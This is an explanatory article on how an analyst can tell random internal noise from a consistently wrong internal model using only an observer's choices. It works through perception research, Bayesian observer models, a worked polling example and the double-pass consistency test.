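# Telling Random Noise from a Wrong Internal Model Using Behavior Alone

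## What noise and a wrong model mean for an observer

People and animals often make worse choices than the available evidence allows. Researchers in perception and decision-making explain these errors in two broad ways. The chooser may follow the right rule unreliably, because attention drifts or a finger slips, or may perfectly follow a rule that is wrong because it rests on a mistaken model of how the world works. Most choosers probably do some of both, and an analyst who can observe only their choices has to work out how much each contributes.

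Researchers use the word *observer* for any person, animal or computer model that receives a stimulus and gives a response. Two hypothetical observers, Nora and Walter, sort the same 100 photographs of a plaster wall into bumps and dents. Half show a bump and half show a dent. The lamp hung above the wall in 80 of them and below it in the other 20 (ten bumps, ten dents). A bump lit from above is bright along its top edge, but so is a dent lit from below, so the shading alone doesn't show which one it is. Each photograph also includes a nail, whose shadow shows where the lamp was.

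Nora reads the shadow correctly but presses the wrong key one time in five. Walter ignores the nail and assumes that light comes from above, but he always presses the key he intends to. He gets all 80 of the high-lamp photographs right and all 20 of the low-lamp photographs wrong. Nora's expected score and Walter's actual score are both 80%.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the scores. An analyst who understands Walter can predict every answer he will give, but nobody can predict which photographs Nora will misjudge. *Leveraging decision consistency to decompose suboptimality in terms of its ultimate predictability* (Wyart, 2019) likewise divides suboptimal behavior into a predictable part and an inherently unpredictable part. If Nora judges each photograph three times and goes with the majority, her error rate falls from 20% to about 10%. Repeating his judgments would leave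 Walter's error rate at 20%, but one sentence about lamps would correct his mistakes.

The difference between noise and a wrong model also matters to anyone trying to infer what a person wants. A shopper who picks the more expensive of two jars of the same jam may have grabbed the wrong jar, may falsely believe the expensive one is better, or may just like the label. Each explanation leads to a different guess about what she will buy next.

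### Stimulus, response and rule

The stimulus, *s*, is everything that reached the observer on a trial. For Nora and Walter, that means the whole photograph, including the nail, not just the label "bump" or "dent". The response, *r*, is the key the observer pressed. A rule is a fixed map from stimuli to responses. Because responses can vary even when the stimulus doesn't, the basic description of behavior is a table of probabilities, P(*r* | *s*), the probability of response *r* given stimulus *s*.

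Nora's probability of a wrong response is 0.2 in every row of her table, while Walter's is 0 in 80 rows and 1 in the other 20. The two tables have the same average but differ from row to row. If an observer's trials don't influence one another, an endless experiment with these photographs would fill in the observer's table exactly and reveal nothing more. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish between two explanations of behavior that agree on every row.

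### Four sources of error

*External variability* is variation in the stimulus that is irrelevant to the correct answer. The height of the lamp is an example, because the question is about the wall. If someone crops the nail out of every photograph, even the best possible observer can only bet on the likelier lamp position and will be right 80% of the time. The other 20% of answers will be wrong through no fault of the observer. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, describe someone watching a flock of birds. Each bird strays a little from the flock's heading, so even the best estimate of that heading varies from one viewing to the next. They call this external noise and use the term broadly, for every feature of the world that shapes the stimulus but isn't what the observer has to report.

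*Internal noise* is the variation in the response that remains when the stimulus and the observer's rule stay fixed. It can arise in the sense organs, individual neurons, or muscles, or from drifts of attention and motivation.

Walter always applies a *misspecified rule*, one that would be right in a world where all lamps hang high. Beck and colleagues count such cases as *suboptimal inference*, a broader term for any computation that extracts less from the evidence than the best rule would. An observer's inference can be suboptimal through ignorance, as when someone who has never heard of convertibles doesn't know what to call a car without a roof. But an observer can also know exactly how the stimuli arise and still be unable to compute the exact answer. Smells, for example, are mixtures of odors, and the mixing is simple to write down. Yet Beck and colleagues point out that the time needed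 to recover the odors exactly grows exponentially with the number of odors that matter, so an observer has to approximate. Chin and Burge, who model how people see natural images, likewise treat stimulus variability, internal noise and suboptimal computations as separate limits on performance.

The remaining source is *randomness in the final choice*, where the observer reaches a verdict and then fails to act on it. This is strictly a kind of internal noise, since it makes responses vary when the stimulus and rule stay the same. It is listed separately because in many models of choice all the randomness enters at this stage, and because it can affect the data differently from noise that enters earlier.

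Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task to separate randomness in the final choice from errors in processing the evidence. Participants watched between 2 and 16 striped patterns, shown at about three a second, and then named the deck of cards the patterns came from. Randomness in the final choice enters once per trial, so it should add the same amount of variability after 16 patterns as after 2. Errors in seeing or weighing each pattern should instead add more variability as the number of patterns grows. The variability of people's choices around the best possible ones grew almost linearly with the number of patterns, which rules out randomness in the final choice as the main source.

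Visual noise didn't explain the errors either. Participants in a second experiment would have needed orientation thresholds of about 21 degrees, but a direct check on the same people found a threshold of 2.4 degrees. That left the middle of the process, where people interpret and add up the evidence. In the fitted model, this stage accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in the other. Those percentages don't show whether people weighed the evidence unreliably or weighed it wrongly in the same way every time.

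### The Bayesian observer and the softmax rule

To call a rule wrong, an analyst needs a right one for comparison. The usual choice is the *Bayesian observer*, an idealized decision-maker that combines what it expected with what it has just seen. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, set out its parts. The *prior*, P(*w*), is the probability the observer gives to each state of the world *w* before looking. The *likelihood*, P(*x* | *w*), is the probability that state *w* would produce the internal response *x* that the observer actually has. Multiplying them gives, up to a scaling constant, the *posterior*, the probability of each state after looking:

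P(*w* | *x*) ∝ P(*x* | *w*) × P(*w*)

A *cost function* specifies how bad each response would be in each state, and the observer picks the response with the lowest expected cost under the posterior.

A cropped photograph shows no nail and is bright along the top. Bumps and dents are equally common, so the prior is 0.5 for each. A bump looks like this when the lamp is high, which has probability 0.8, and a dent looks like this when the lamp is low, which has probability 0.2. The posterior for "bump" is therefore (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.8. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the Bayesian observer answers "bump".

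Walter also answers "bump". He is completely certain, because his prior gives low lamps zero probability, but he presses the same key. On cropped photographs, Walter and the ideal observer always agree. His choices reveal his mistaken belief only when the nail is in the picture and he ignores it. A misspecified observer may therefore reason correctly from a wrong prior or a wrong likelihood, and whether the error affects its performance depends on the task.

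Nora is a *noisy optimal observer*, meaning that she uses the best rule but has internal noise. Her noise enters at the very end, but noise can also enter within the Bayesian calculation. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) compared a large set of observer models and traced most of the subjects' variability to noisy estimates of the prior and variability in the decision process. A prior that fluctuates from trial to trial counts as internal noise, even though it is wrong on nearly every trial, because two showings of the same stimulus would meet different priors and the resulting errors wouldn't recur.

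An observer can have a wrong model of its own noise. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge the average orientation of an array of striped patches. They argue that people allow for the noise in their early vision but not for the noise that arises later, when they combine patches that disagree. If so, a single observer has both random noise and a systematic error from failing to allow for some of it.

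For choices among options with different values, the standard way to add randomness is the *softmax choice rule*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. If option *a* has value *V*(*a*), the observer picks it with probability

P(*a*) = exp(β*V*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*V*(*b*))

where the sum runs over all the options *b*. The single parameter β sets how closely choices track value. At β = 0 the observer picks at random, and as β grows the best option wins nearly every time. With two options only the difference in value counts. If the better option is worth one unit more, β = 1 gives it a 73% chance and β = 3 gives it 95%. Costly mistakes come out rarer than cheap ones, which is a large part of the rule's appeal.

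If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, fitting the softmax rule to the sorters' 80% success rate gives β ≈ 1.39 for both Nora and Walter. This value describes the randomness in Nora's choices, but Walter's choices have no randomness, so his β reflects only what the analyst doesn't know. Doubling the payment for correct answers would reveal the mistake of treating Walter as noisy. The softmax rule with the same β predicts 94% correct, but Walter would stay at 80% because he already thinks he is right every time.

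### Bias and variance

When the response is a number, such as an estimate of length, analysts often measure error by its average square. That average splits exactly into two parts. Let *L* be the true length, *e* the observer's estimate on one occasion, and *m* the average of such estimates. Then

average of (*e* − *L*)² = (*m* − *L*)² + average of (*e* − *m*)²

This follows from writing *e* − *L* as (*e* − *m*) + (*m* − *L*), squaring it, and averaging. The cross term disappears because *e* − *m* averages to zero. The squared *bias*, (*m* − *L*)², measures how far the observer is off on average, and the *variance*, the average of (*e* − *m*)², measures how much the estimates scatter.

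Suppose two observers repeatedly estimate the length of a 100 mm line. The first observer's estimates average 100 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm, so they have no bias and a variance of 25 mm². The second observer says 105 mm every time, which gives a squared bias of 25 mm² and no variance. In this example, bias and variance appear to distinguish a wrong rule from noise.

An observer's estimates can vary even when nothing about them is random. Suppose someone always says 105 for a bright line and 95 for a dim one, and half the lines are bright. Over all 100 mm lines the estimates average 100, so the bias is zero and the variance is 25, exactly as for the noisy observer. If the analyst treats bright and dim lines separately, the variance drops to zero and the entire error becomes bias. To tell noise from a wrong rule, the analyst therefore needs the *deterministic bias*, the part of the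 departure from the best rule that recurs when the same complete stimulus, here including brightness, recurs.

*Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* divides variable errors into "noise", meaning intrinsic randomness, and "variance", meaning oversensitivity to particular observations. An observer with high "variance" in this sense could still give the same answer to the same evidence every time.

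### "Noise" depends on what the analyst recorded

The observer with the bright and dim lines is an instance of something general. Suppose the analyst has kept only a summary *t* of each stimulus, say the length of the line or the label "bump". The variance of responses given that summary is the sum of two terms:

Var(*r* | *t*) = average of Var(*r* | *s*) + variance of the mean response to *s*

Both terms on the right are computed over the stimuli *s* that share the summary *t*. The average of Var(*r* | *s*) is the scatter that remains when the stimulus is fully specified. The other term arises because the observer responds differently, and perhaps quite consistently, to stimuli that the analyst has grouped together.

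If each of the sorters' responses is labeled 1 when wrong and 0 when right, the variance of the labels is 0.16 for both sorters. It breaks down as 0.16 + 0 for Nora and 0 + 0.16 for Walter. An analyst can't see this difference from the labels without also knowing the height of the lamp.

Beck and colleagues describe the same thing in a recognizer of handwritten digits. It uses a crude approximation of the range of shapes each digit can take, so it misreads certain rotated 2s as 3s. An observer who logged only that a 2 was shown would find the recognizer mostly right, with occasional errors that seem random, while one who kept the images would find that none of the errors were random.

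The information an analyst is missing may lie outside the stimulus. Rahnev and Denison note that in perceptual tasks people's responses very often depend on the previous trial, usually by repeating the previous response. An analyst who ignores the order of trials will count that dependence as random variation. Pooling data across people causes a similar error. Rahnev and Denison reanalyzed an experiment in which 17 observers each completed four sessions of judging which way a grating tilted. In studies of this sort the group as a whole tends to look close to unbiased, but 57 of the 68 sessions showed a significant bias toward one answer, and each person's bias was fairly stable from day to day. Some of what would look like random variation in the pooled data therefore came from differences between observers.

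Measuring more can also explain apparent noise inside the brain. Visual neurons rarely respond the same way twice to the same image. In *Is there signal in the noise?*, Ecker and Tolias discuss evidence that much of this variability comes from slow swings in excitability, presumably due to things like arousal or anesthesia. How much variability would remain if someone could measure everything is an open question, and behavior alone won't answer it. But on average, recording more can only shrink the unexplained part, so with enough data the scatter an analyst measures is an upper bound on the observer's true randomness.

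### Two separate questions

An analyst can ask whether errors are repeatable, meaning that the same stimulus in the same circumstances would bring the same response again. The answer comes mostly from data. The direct approach, used in the double-pass test, is to show each stimulus twice and count how often the responses agree.

A repeatable pattern is not necessarily an error. Rahnev and Denison give the example of people trying to detect a faint signal, some of whom say "nothing there" more often than the experimenter's scoring would recommend. They may be using a bad rule. But a false alarm can feel like a lie, and extra caution is the right policy for a person who minds lying more than missing a signal. An ideal observer would also favor "nothing there" if the blank stimulus produced less variable internal responses than the signal. More trials would measure the pattern more precisely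 but wouldn't show which explanation is true. Choosing between them requires an assumption about what the person wants or believes, which is a bigger problem when the analyst is trying to infer what the person wants.

Rahnev and Denison conclude that general claims about whether perceptual decisions are optimal are meaningless, and they prefer detailed models of what observers do. Even if one doesn't go that far, the same behavior can be right or wrong depending on what the experimenter rewards. If the experimenter had paid only for photographs with a high lamp, Walter's rule would have been flawless, and he would have pressed exactly the same keys.

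## How a fixed wrong rule can look like noise

Walter's mistakes are easy to spot once someone records where the lamp was, because they all fall on the same 20 photographs. Many wrong rules are harder to detect. They produce small errors on nearly every trial, some too high and some too low, and these errors form the same bell curve that random noise would produce.

### The politician's two polls

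Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a politician who hires two polling companies to measure her approval rating every week. Company A asks 900 people and company B asks 100. Her true approval stays at 60%. Each week she has to combine the two companies' figures, *d*A and *d*B, into one estimate.

The best estimate weights every person polled equally, so A's figure gets a weight of 0.9 and B's gets 0.1. But the politician assumes that the companies poll the same number of people, so she takes the plain average. The same two figures always lead her to the same estimate, so nothing in her calculation is random. She is a misspecified observer, meaning that her model of where her evidence comes from is wrong.

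The cost of her mistake is easy to work out. A poll of *n* people has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*, which is about 0.000267 for A and 0.0024 for B. When independent figures are added with weights, each variance counts in proportion to its squared weight:

best weights: 0.9² × 0.000267 + 0.1² × 0.0024 = 0.00024

equal weights: 0.5² × 0.000267 + 0.5² × 0.0024 = 0.00067

The standard deviations are 1.55 and 2.58 percentage points. Both estimates are right on average, but hers is no more precise than a single poll of 360 people, even though the companies questioned 1,000.

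Now suppose a rival gets the same polls and weights them correctly, but he is careless, and his final figure picks up a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2.07 points. That error has a variance of 0.00043. Added to the 0.00024 that comes from the polls, it gives 0.00067, the same as hers. The rival is a noisy optimal observer. An analyst who sees only the weekly estimates will find the same average, the same variance and practically the same bell curve for both politicians, and more weeks of data won't help. (Polls count whole people, so her estimates move in tiny steps and his needn't, but rounding to the nearest point hides that.)

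The imitation works so well because of the way her error arises. Subtracting the best estimate from the plain average leaves 0.4 × (*d*B − *d*A), so her error on any week is 0.4 times the disagreement between the polls. Four made-up weeks show the pattern:

| Poll A | Poll B | Best estimate | Her estimate | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 55 | 60.4 | 58.0 | −2.4 |
| 59 | 64 | 59.5 | 61.5 | +2.0 |
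| 60 | 61 | 60.1 | 60.5 | +0.4 |
| 62 | 58 | 61.6 | 60.0 | −1.6 |

Her error averages zero, because both polls center on 60%, and its variance is 0.4² × 0.00267, or 0.00043, the same as the variance of the rival's carelessness. Her error is also uncorrelated with the best estimate, because otherwise she could use the disagreement between the polls to improve on an estimate that is already the best. To anyone who can't see the polls, her error therefore behaves like added noise. Anyone who can see them can predict her estimate exactly, but the rival's will still vary randomly.

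### What the analyst has to leave out

The analyst in this story recorded the true approval rating and the politician's estimate, but not the disagreement between the polls, which was the only thing the politician's rule mishandled.

As before, let *s* be the complete stimulus and *t* the analyst's summary of it. Let *f*(*s*) be the fixed wrong rule's response and *g*(*s*) the best rule's response. In general, the wrong rule looks like noise if, for every recorded *t*, the responses *f*(*s*) to the stimuli that share that summary have the same distribution as *g*(*s*) plus random noise. This can happen only when the summary omits features that make *f* and *g* differ. If the summary included all of them, the gap between the two rules would be the same whenever *t* recurred, and the analyst would see a bias.

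For a perfect imitation, the analyst must leave out the right features, and the gap must also average out to about zero for each summary. Otherwise the analyst will need a bias term as well as a noise term. The gap's distribution must also have a shape that noise could plausibly have. Shape doesn't matter for yes-or-no responses, because the only number to match for each summary is the probability of a "yes". Walter's errors are far from bell-shaped, but an analyst who doesn't record the lamp can imitate them with a coin that comes up "wrong" 20% of the time.

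Much perception research relies on a summary of this kind. In a typical experiment, people say whether a sound came from the left or the right, and the analyst plots the share of "right" answers against the sound's position. The analyst describes the resulting S-shaped *psychometric curve* mainly by its midpoint (the bias) and its steepness (the sensitivity). Shivkumar, Cappelloni and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring sources of suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, worked out what such a curve can reveal about a Bayesian observer with several possible flaws. Noise in the observation makes the curve shallower, but so does imprecise computation, which they modeled as basing the answer on a limited number of random samples from the posterior. Infinitely many combinations of the two produce exactly the same steepness.

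The midpoint is just as ambiguous. A person who wrongly expects sounds to come from the left and a person who wrongly expects "left" to be the correct answer more often can produce the same shifted curve. To separate the components, Shivkumar and colleagues needed a richer task, in which shapes appeared on the screen alongside the sounds. In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) make the same point about Bayesian models in general, that different combinations of priors, likelihoods and costs can yield results that no experimenter could tell apart. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about recovering those parts from behavior.

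### A filter, a network and a digit reader

The politician is a toy example, and realistic perceptual systems may not behave like her. Beck and colleagues offer three more cases, all simulations or schematic examples.

In the simplest example from Beck and colleagues, a unit must classify a striped patch as tilting 5 degrees one way or the other. Every pixel carries a little random noise, which stands for noise in the eye. The unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and the full set of weights is called its *filter*. One unit has the best possible filter for these patches, while another has a filter suited to stripes twice as fine. Beck and colleagues scaled both so that the average response was 1, then showed each unit 100 patches with the same tilt but fresh pixel noise. The mismatched unit's responses had a standard deviation 54 times as large as the other unit's.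 They conclude that the filter accounts for more than 98% of the mismatched unit's variability. That figure compares standard deviations (1 − 1/54); in terms of variance, the share would be over 99.9%.

The ratio is huge because the mismatched filter barely picks up the pattern that distinguishes the two tilts. The filter and the pattern are each a list of numbers, one per pixel, so both are directions in a space with one dimension per pixel. Boosting the filter's weak response to the required average also boosts the noise, which grows as 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. A ratio of 54 corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees, which is almost a right angle.

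The wrong filter amplifies noise from another source, so it is a stretch to say that the filter causes the resulting scatter. With no pixel noise, neither unit would vary at all. The politician's error has the same structure, because her polls would always agree if the companies could ask everyone. But an analyst can look up her polls, whereas a record of the stimulus doesn't include noise inside the eye.

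The cue-combination network is more like a brain. One group of simulated neurons encodes an object's position from sight, another encodes it from sound, and both feed an output group that combines the two. Output neurons fire at random, with a probability that depends on their input, so the network has internal noise as well as unreliable evidence. Beck and colleagues varied the number of output neurons. When the connections weighted sight and sound correctly, adding neurons brought the variance of the network's position estimates down toward the lowest value the inputs allow. When the connections gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, the variance leveled off well above that value, however many neurons they added.

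In the polling example, suppose the careless rival hires 100 clerks, each of whom weights the polls correctly but makes an independent slip of 2.07 points. Averaging their answers shrinks the combined slip to about 0.2 points and lowers the standard deviation of the final estimate to 1.56, almost the best possible. If the misinformed politician hires 100 clerks and tells them all to use equal weights, they will all give her the same number, so averaging will leave her standard deviation at 2.58.

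The digit recognizer can make errors without internal noise. An image with *N* pixels is a point in a space with *N* dimensions. Gradually rotating a handwritten 2 moves its point along a curve, and rotating a 3 traces a different curve. These curves are hard to model, so the recognizer approximates each one with straight pieces that touch it at a few familiar examples. It then assigns a new image to the digit whose straight piece is nearest. Far from the familiar examples, the curve for 2 bends away from its straight pieces, so some perfectly formed 2s are closer to a straight piece for 3, and the recognizer labels them as 3s.

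### How a noise parameter absorbs a wrong rule

Analysts usually build an imitator by accident, when they assume that an observer follows the best rule and then fit a noise parameter. For the misinformed politician, that parameter comes out at 2.07 points. The fit will be excellent, and the analyst won't be able to tell from it that the parameter reflects a false belief about sample sizes.

The error becomes visible when conditions change. If company B starts asking 900 people too, equal weights become correct and the standard deviation of the politician's estimates falls to 1.15 points, but the fitted model still includes 2.07 points of noise, so it predicts 2.37.

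Beck and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in neuroscience. Shadlen and colleagues argued in 1996 that the activity of motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys was too reliable to explain how often the monkeys chose wrongly, so their model needed "pooling noise" somewhere between those neurons and the motor areas. Later work suggested that on most trials monkeys stop collecting evidence early, once they have enough to commit to an answer. An animal that uses only the first half of equally informative evidence has twice the variance of one that uses it all. Beck and colleagues predict that a model with early stopping won't need the pooling noise, though they don't fit such a model.

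The most detailed look at this problem in human data comes from Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*. Their 30 participants saw four tilted ellipses and said whether one of them was a target. Targets leaned clockwise on average and the other ellipses leaned counterclockwise, but in most conditions the two ranges of tilt overlapped. The best rule first turns the tilt of each ellipse, *x*, into a number that measures the evidence for a target:

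evidence = exp(2μ*x* / (σ² + σ²ext))

Here μ is the average tilt of a target, σ is the standard deviation of the observer's sensory noise, and σext is the standard deviation of the tilts around their average. The observer averages the four numbers, takes the logarithm, and answers "present" if the result is above zero.

To use the rule, an observer needs a belief about the variances in the denominator, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose μ is 5 degrees and the two variances add up to 20, but an observer thinks they add up to 40. One display has ellipses at 4, −5, −6 and −3 degrees, with clockwise as positive, and another has all four ellipses at 1.32 degrees. Under the best rule, both displays score 0.66, so the answer is "present" both times. The mistaken observer scores the first display −0.08 and answers "absent", then scores the second 0.33 and answers "present". If an analyst describes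 each display only by its score under the best rule, the two displays will appear identical, and the observer's different answers will look exactly like noise.

Stengård and van den Berg checked how general this is by simulating a million trials and comparing the best rule's score with the scores of observers that had various flaws. Some flaws were random, such as noise in the evidence from each ellipse, and others were fixed false beliefs, such as an overestimate of σext. In every case the errors in the score formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, sometimes with a nonzero average. They concluded that fitting a separate model for each flaw would be pointless, so they represented all the flaws with a single bell-shaped term added to the score, with an adjustable average and spread. They call this term "late noise", but a participant with a false belief about σext and no randomness at all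 would still get a sizable value for it.

A Bayesian rule with late noise fit people's answers far better than the same rule without it. When participants could look for as long as they liked, their answers changed gradually from "absent" to "present" as the score passed zero, whereas a perfect observer's would have switched abruptly. Across all conditions, their ability to tell displays with a target from displays without one was 18.1% below the best possible.

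That figure depended on how tightly Stengård and van den Berg constrained the other parameters. Their models also had a *lapse rate*, the share of trials on which a person guesses. For the main analysis, they held the sensory noise and the lapse rate to plausible values, based partly on a separate test of how well each person could judge a single ellipse. When they removed those constraints, the average lapse rate rose from 3.7% to 13.7%, and to above 50% for a few people. The apparent shortfall shrank from 18.1% to 11.7%. Both analyses used the same answers, but without the constraints, some of the poor inference could be counted as guessing.

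Even in the restrained fits, the estimates of sensory noise were visibly higher in the condition where the tilts overlapped most, although the ellipses looked nearly the same as in the other conditions. Stengård and van den Berg think it implausible that people's eyesight differed that much between conditions, and they suspect that the sensory parameter was absorbing errors of inference there too.

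Modelers sometimes rely on this absorption. Acerbi and colleagues, whose comparison of observer models traced most variability to noisy priors and variable decisions, used a smooth version of a prior that participants had seen on the screen in discrete form, assuming that any resulting errors could be "absorbed by other model components". This shortcut is reasonable for prediction, but it makes the fitted noise harder to interpret. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, note the same ambiguity in studies of learning, where a model may predict a person's choices badly because the model is wrong or because the person is erratic.

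### Does suboptimal inference dominate?

Beck and colleagues show that a wrong rule can look like noise. They also argue that suboptimal inference is probably the largest source of variability in behavior in most tasks of interest, especially complex ones.

They argue that the brain has so many neurons that independent noise in each of them should mostly average out, as it did in the network. Wrong weights don't average out, and the brain can't avoid something like them on a hard problem, because an exact solution would take far too long. The harder the problem, the cruder the approximation has to be, and the more variability it should add. They point out that engineers have long taken this for granted. In 2012, digital cameras already had better optics than the human eye, but software was still much worse than people at recognizing what was in a picture because its algorithms were inadequate.

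This is good evidence that wrong rules matter, but weaker evidence of how much they matter compared with noise. The network's output neurons fire independently of one another, and independent noise is the only kind that adding neurons is sure to remove. A lapse of attention or a dip in motivation affects many neurons at once, so averaging over them wouldn't get rid of it. The sizes of the effects also depend on the modelers' choices. The mismatched filter was tuned to stripes twice as fine as the real ones, and a smaller mismatch would have hurt performance less. No one knows how badly mismatched the filters in a human brain are for a given task.

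The brain's approximations could also be random. An observer that draws a few samples from the posterior and chooses the majority answer is using suboptimal inference, but its errors will vary across repeats of the same stimulus. Beck and colleagues accept that sampling might add a lot of variability when the samples are few. They also make exceptions for animals with few neurons, such as insects, and for situations where unpredictability is useful, such as evading a predator.

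For experimental support in complex tasks, Beck and colleagues cite Tjan and colleagues (1995), who measured how efficiently people recognize three-dimensional objects in visual noise. Efficiency compares people's performance with that of an ideal observer. Low efficiency means that people lose information somewhere, but internal noise lowers efficiency just as a wrong rule does, so efficiency alone can't show which is the cause. Beck and colleagues also propose their own tests, which involve changing the type of stimulus.

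Later studies support parts of the claim. *Noise in Cognition* also attributes most of the variability to the thinking between sensing and responding, and less to noise in the senses or the response. But it treats that variability as real noise and suggests that the brain produces it by sampling. The Drugowitsch Lab (2020) announced a study showing that variable behavior can result from suboptimal assumptions rather than noisy neurons, though the study doesn't establish how common this is. By contrast, in *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that even flexible neural networks couldn't account for the extra variability in people's choices in a task about exploring uncertain options.

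Stengård and van den Berg estimated how much each source contributed to lost performance. With unlimited viewing time, flawed computation accounted for 92.6% of the loss and sensory noise for the rest. When the ellipses appeared for only 67 milliseconds, the share from flawed computation fell to 27.0%, so the main source of loss can depend on viewing time. "Flawed computation" includes both random slips and fixed false beliefs. Stengård and van den Berg wanted to separate the different flaws but couldn't, because they affected people's answers in nearly identical ways. They recommend collecting richer data, such as confidence ratings. An easier addition is to show people the same display again.

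## Showing the same stimulus twice

The two politicians produced indistinguishable estimates, but an analyst could tell them apart by showing each of them the same pair of polls twice. Given 61% from company A and 55% from company B, the misinformed politician will say 58.0% both times, but her careless rival might say 59% and then 62%. The analyst doesn't need to know how either of them combines the polls, or even what the right answer is. Psychologists call an experiment that repeats every stimulus a *double-pass test*.

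### Running the test

In a typical version, a person looks for a faint pattern in visual static, like that on an untuned television. The computer generates new static for every trial. To repeat a stimulus, the experimenter has to save the static dot for dot, because the same pattern in different static is a different stimulus. Alvarez and Konkle, in *Decision-margin consistency*, asked people to name objects in briefly shown images, each followed by a burst of static. Whenever an image was repeated, they used the same burst, so that a change in the static couldn't explain a change in the answer.

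After a delay, the computer shows the saved stimuli again, usually in a new order and without warning. The analyst then calculates the *choice consistency*, the fraction of stimuli that received the same response both times. A wrong answer given twice counts as a match. Walter would score 100%, while Nora, with her 20% error rate, would give the same answer twice on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the photographs.

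The raw count is misleading when a person favors one answer. Someone who ignores the screen and says "yes" at random on 90% of trials will still match on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the pairs. One common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The random yes-sayer gets a kappa of zero. To estimate how noisy a person is, researchers usually include the bias in a model of the decision and look for the amount of noise that reproduces both the share of "yes" answers and the agreement between the two showings.

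### Turning agreement into noise

The usual model assumes that the observer boils each stimulus down to a single number, the *decision variable*, and says "yes" when that number exceeds a criterion. On the two passes its values are

*D*₁ = *S* + *N*₁ and *D*₂ = *S* + *N*₂

*S* is the part that the stimulus determines, through whatever rule the observer uses, right or wrong. *N*₁ and *N*₂ are separate draws of internal noise. Because the noise terms are independent of each other and of *S*, the only thing the two passes share is *S*. Their covariance is therefore the variance of *S*, and their correlation is

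ρ = σ*S*² / (σ*S*² + σ*N*²)

This is the stimulus-driven share of the variance. The analyst sees only which side of the criterion the decision variable fell on, so the next step is to calculate how often two correlated numbers fall on the same side.

Suppose that everything is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and that the criterion sits at the average, so the observer has no bias. After shifting the average to zero and scaling the variance to 1, the two passes can be written as *D*₁ = *X* and *D*₂ = ρ*X* + √(1 − ρ²)*Y*, where *X* and *Y* are independent. Each pair of trials is then a point (*X*, *Y*) on a plane, and every direction from the center is equally likely. *D*₁ changes sign across one line through the center and *D*₂ changes sign across another, at an angle of arccos ρ to it. The answers differ only when the point lands in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines. Those wedges take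 up arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so

agreement = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Going the other way, an analyst who has measured the agreement can recover the correlation and then the ratio of internal noise to the stimulus-driven part:

ρ = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2))

σ*N*/σ*S* = √(1/ρ − 1)

Both politicians now judge twice, from the same polls, whether approval is above or below 60%. The polls fully determine the misinformed politician's estimate, so the correlation between her two estimates is 1 and she always gives the same answer. The rival's estimates have a variance of 0.00067, of which the polls account for 0.00024. His correlation is therefore 0.36, he gives the same answer about 62% of the time, and his noise ratio is 1.33. Comparing their answers with the best possible ones would not distinguish the two politicians, because each matches the best answer about 70% of the time.

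The correlation ρ also shows how much of a loss in precision noise can explain. An observer who applies the best rule and then adds noise keeps a fraction ρ of the available precision (one divided by the variance). Both politicians achieve 36% of the precision the polls allow. Noise explains the rival's whole loss, since the rival's ρ is also 0.36. The misinformed politician has a ρ of 1, so noise explains none of her loss, which must come from her rule.

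Agreement between the two passes doesn't show where the noise enters. Cabrera, Lu and Dosher (2015), in *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks*, distinguish noise in how the observer registers the stimulus from noise in the decision criterion, which may vary from trial to trial. A yes-or-no test with two passes provides four measurements, but their model has five unknowns. The measurements are the rate of "yes" answers with the signal present, the rate with it absent, and the agreement in each case. If people instead rate their confidence on a three-point scale, the model has seven unknowns, but the ratings and their patterns of agreement provide ten measurements. In simulations, Cabrera and colleagues could then estimate the two kinds of noise separately.

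### From Green to Neri

The method became established in hearing research, where David Green used it in 1964 to study how people detect faint sounds. He estimated that internal noise was about as large as the effect of the random variation in his stimuli. Burgess and Colborne applied the method to vision in 1988 and estimated that internal noise was about 0.75 times as large as the effect of stimulus variation in a simple detection task.

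In 2010 the vision scientist Peter Neri compiled more than 400 estimates of the ratio from 40 people across 20 projects, with tasks ranging from detecting bursts of sound to telling apart details of natural scenes. The mean was 1.35, with a wide spread (standard deviation 0.75). *Intrinsic noise*, Neri's later summary of his research, gives the average as roughly 1.4 in one place and about 1.3 in another, both of which are approximations of 1.35.

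The ratio compares standard deviations. A ratio of 1.35 means that internal noise moves the decision variable 1.35 times as far as the random part of the stimulus does. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so among trials with the same signal, internal noise accounts for about 65% of the variance in the decision variable and the random part of the stimulus for 35%. The careless politician, with a ratio of 1.33, is about as noisy as the average person in Neri's survey.

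Yet Neri's observers typically gave the same answer on about three pairs out of four, well above the politician's 62%, because they had a signal to detect, which pushes both answers in the same direction. In a task with two options, someone who is right 76% of the time and has a noise ratio of 1.35 should give the same answer on about 71% of pairs. An analyst who put that 71% directly into the arcsine formula would get a ratio of 0.79 and badly underestimate the noise. Neri avoided this by fitting accuracy and agreement together.

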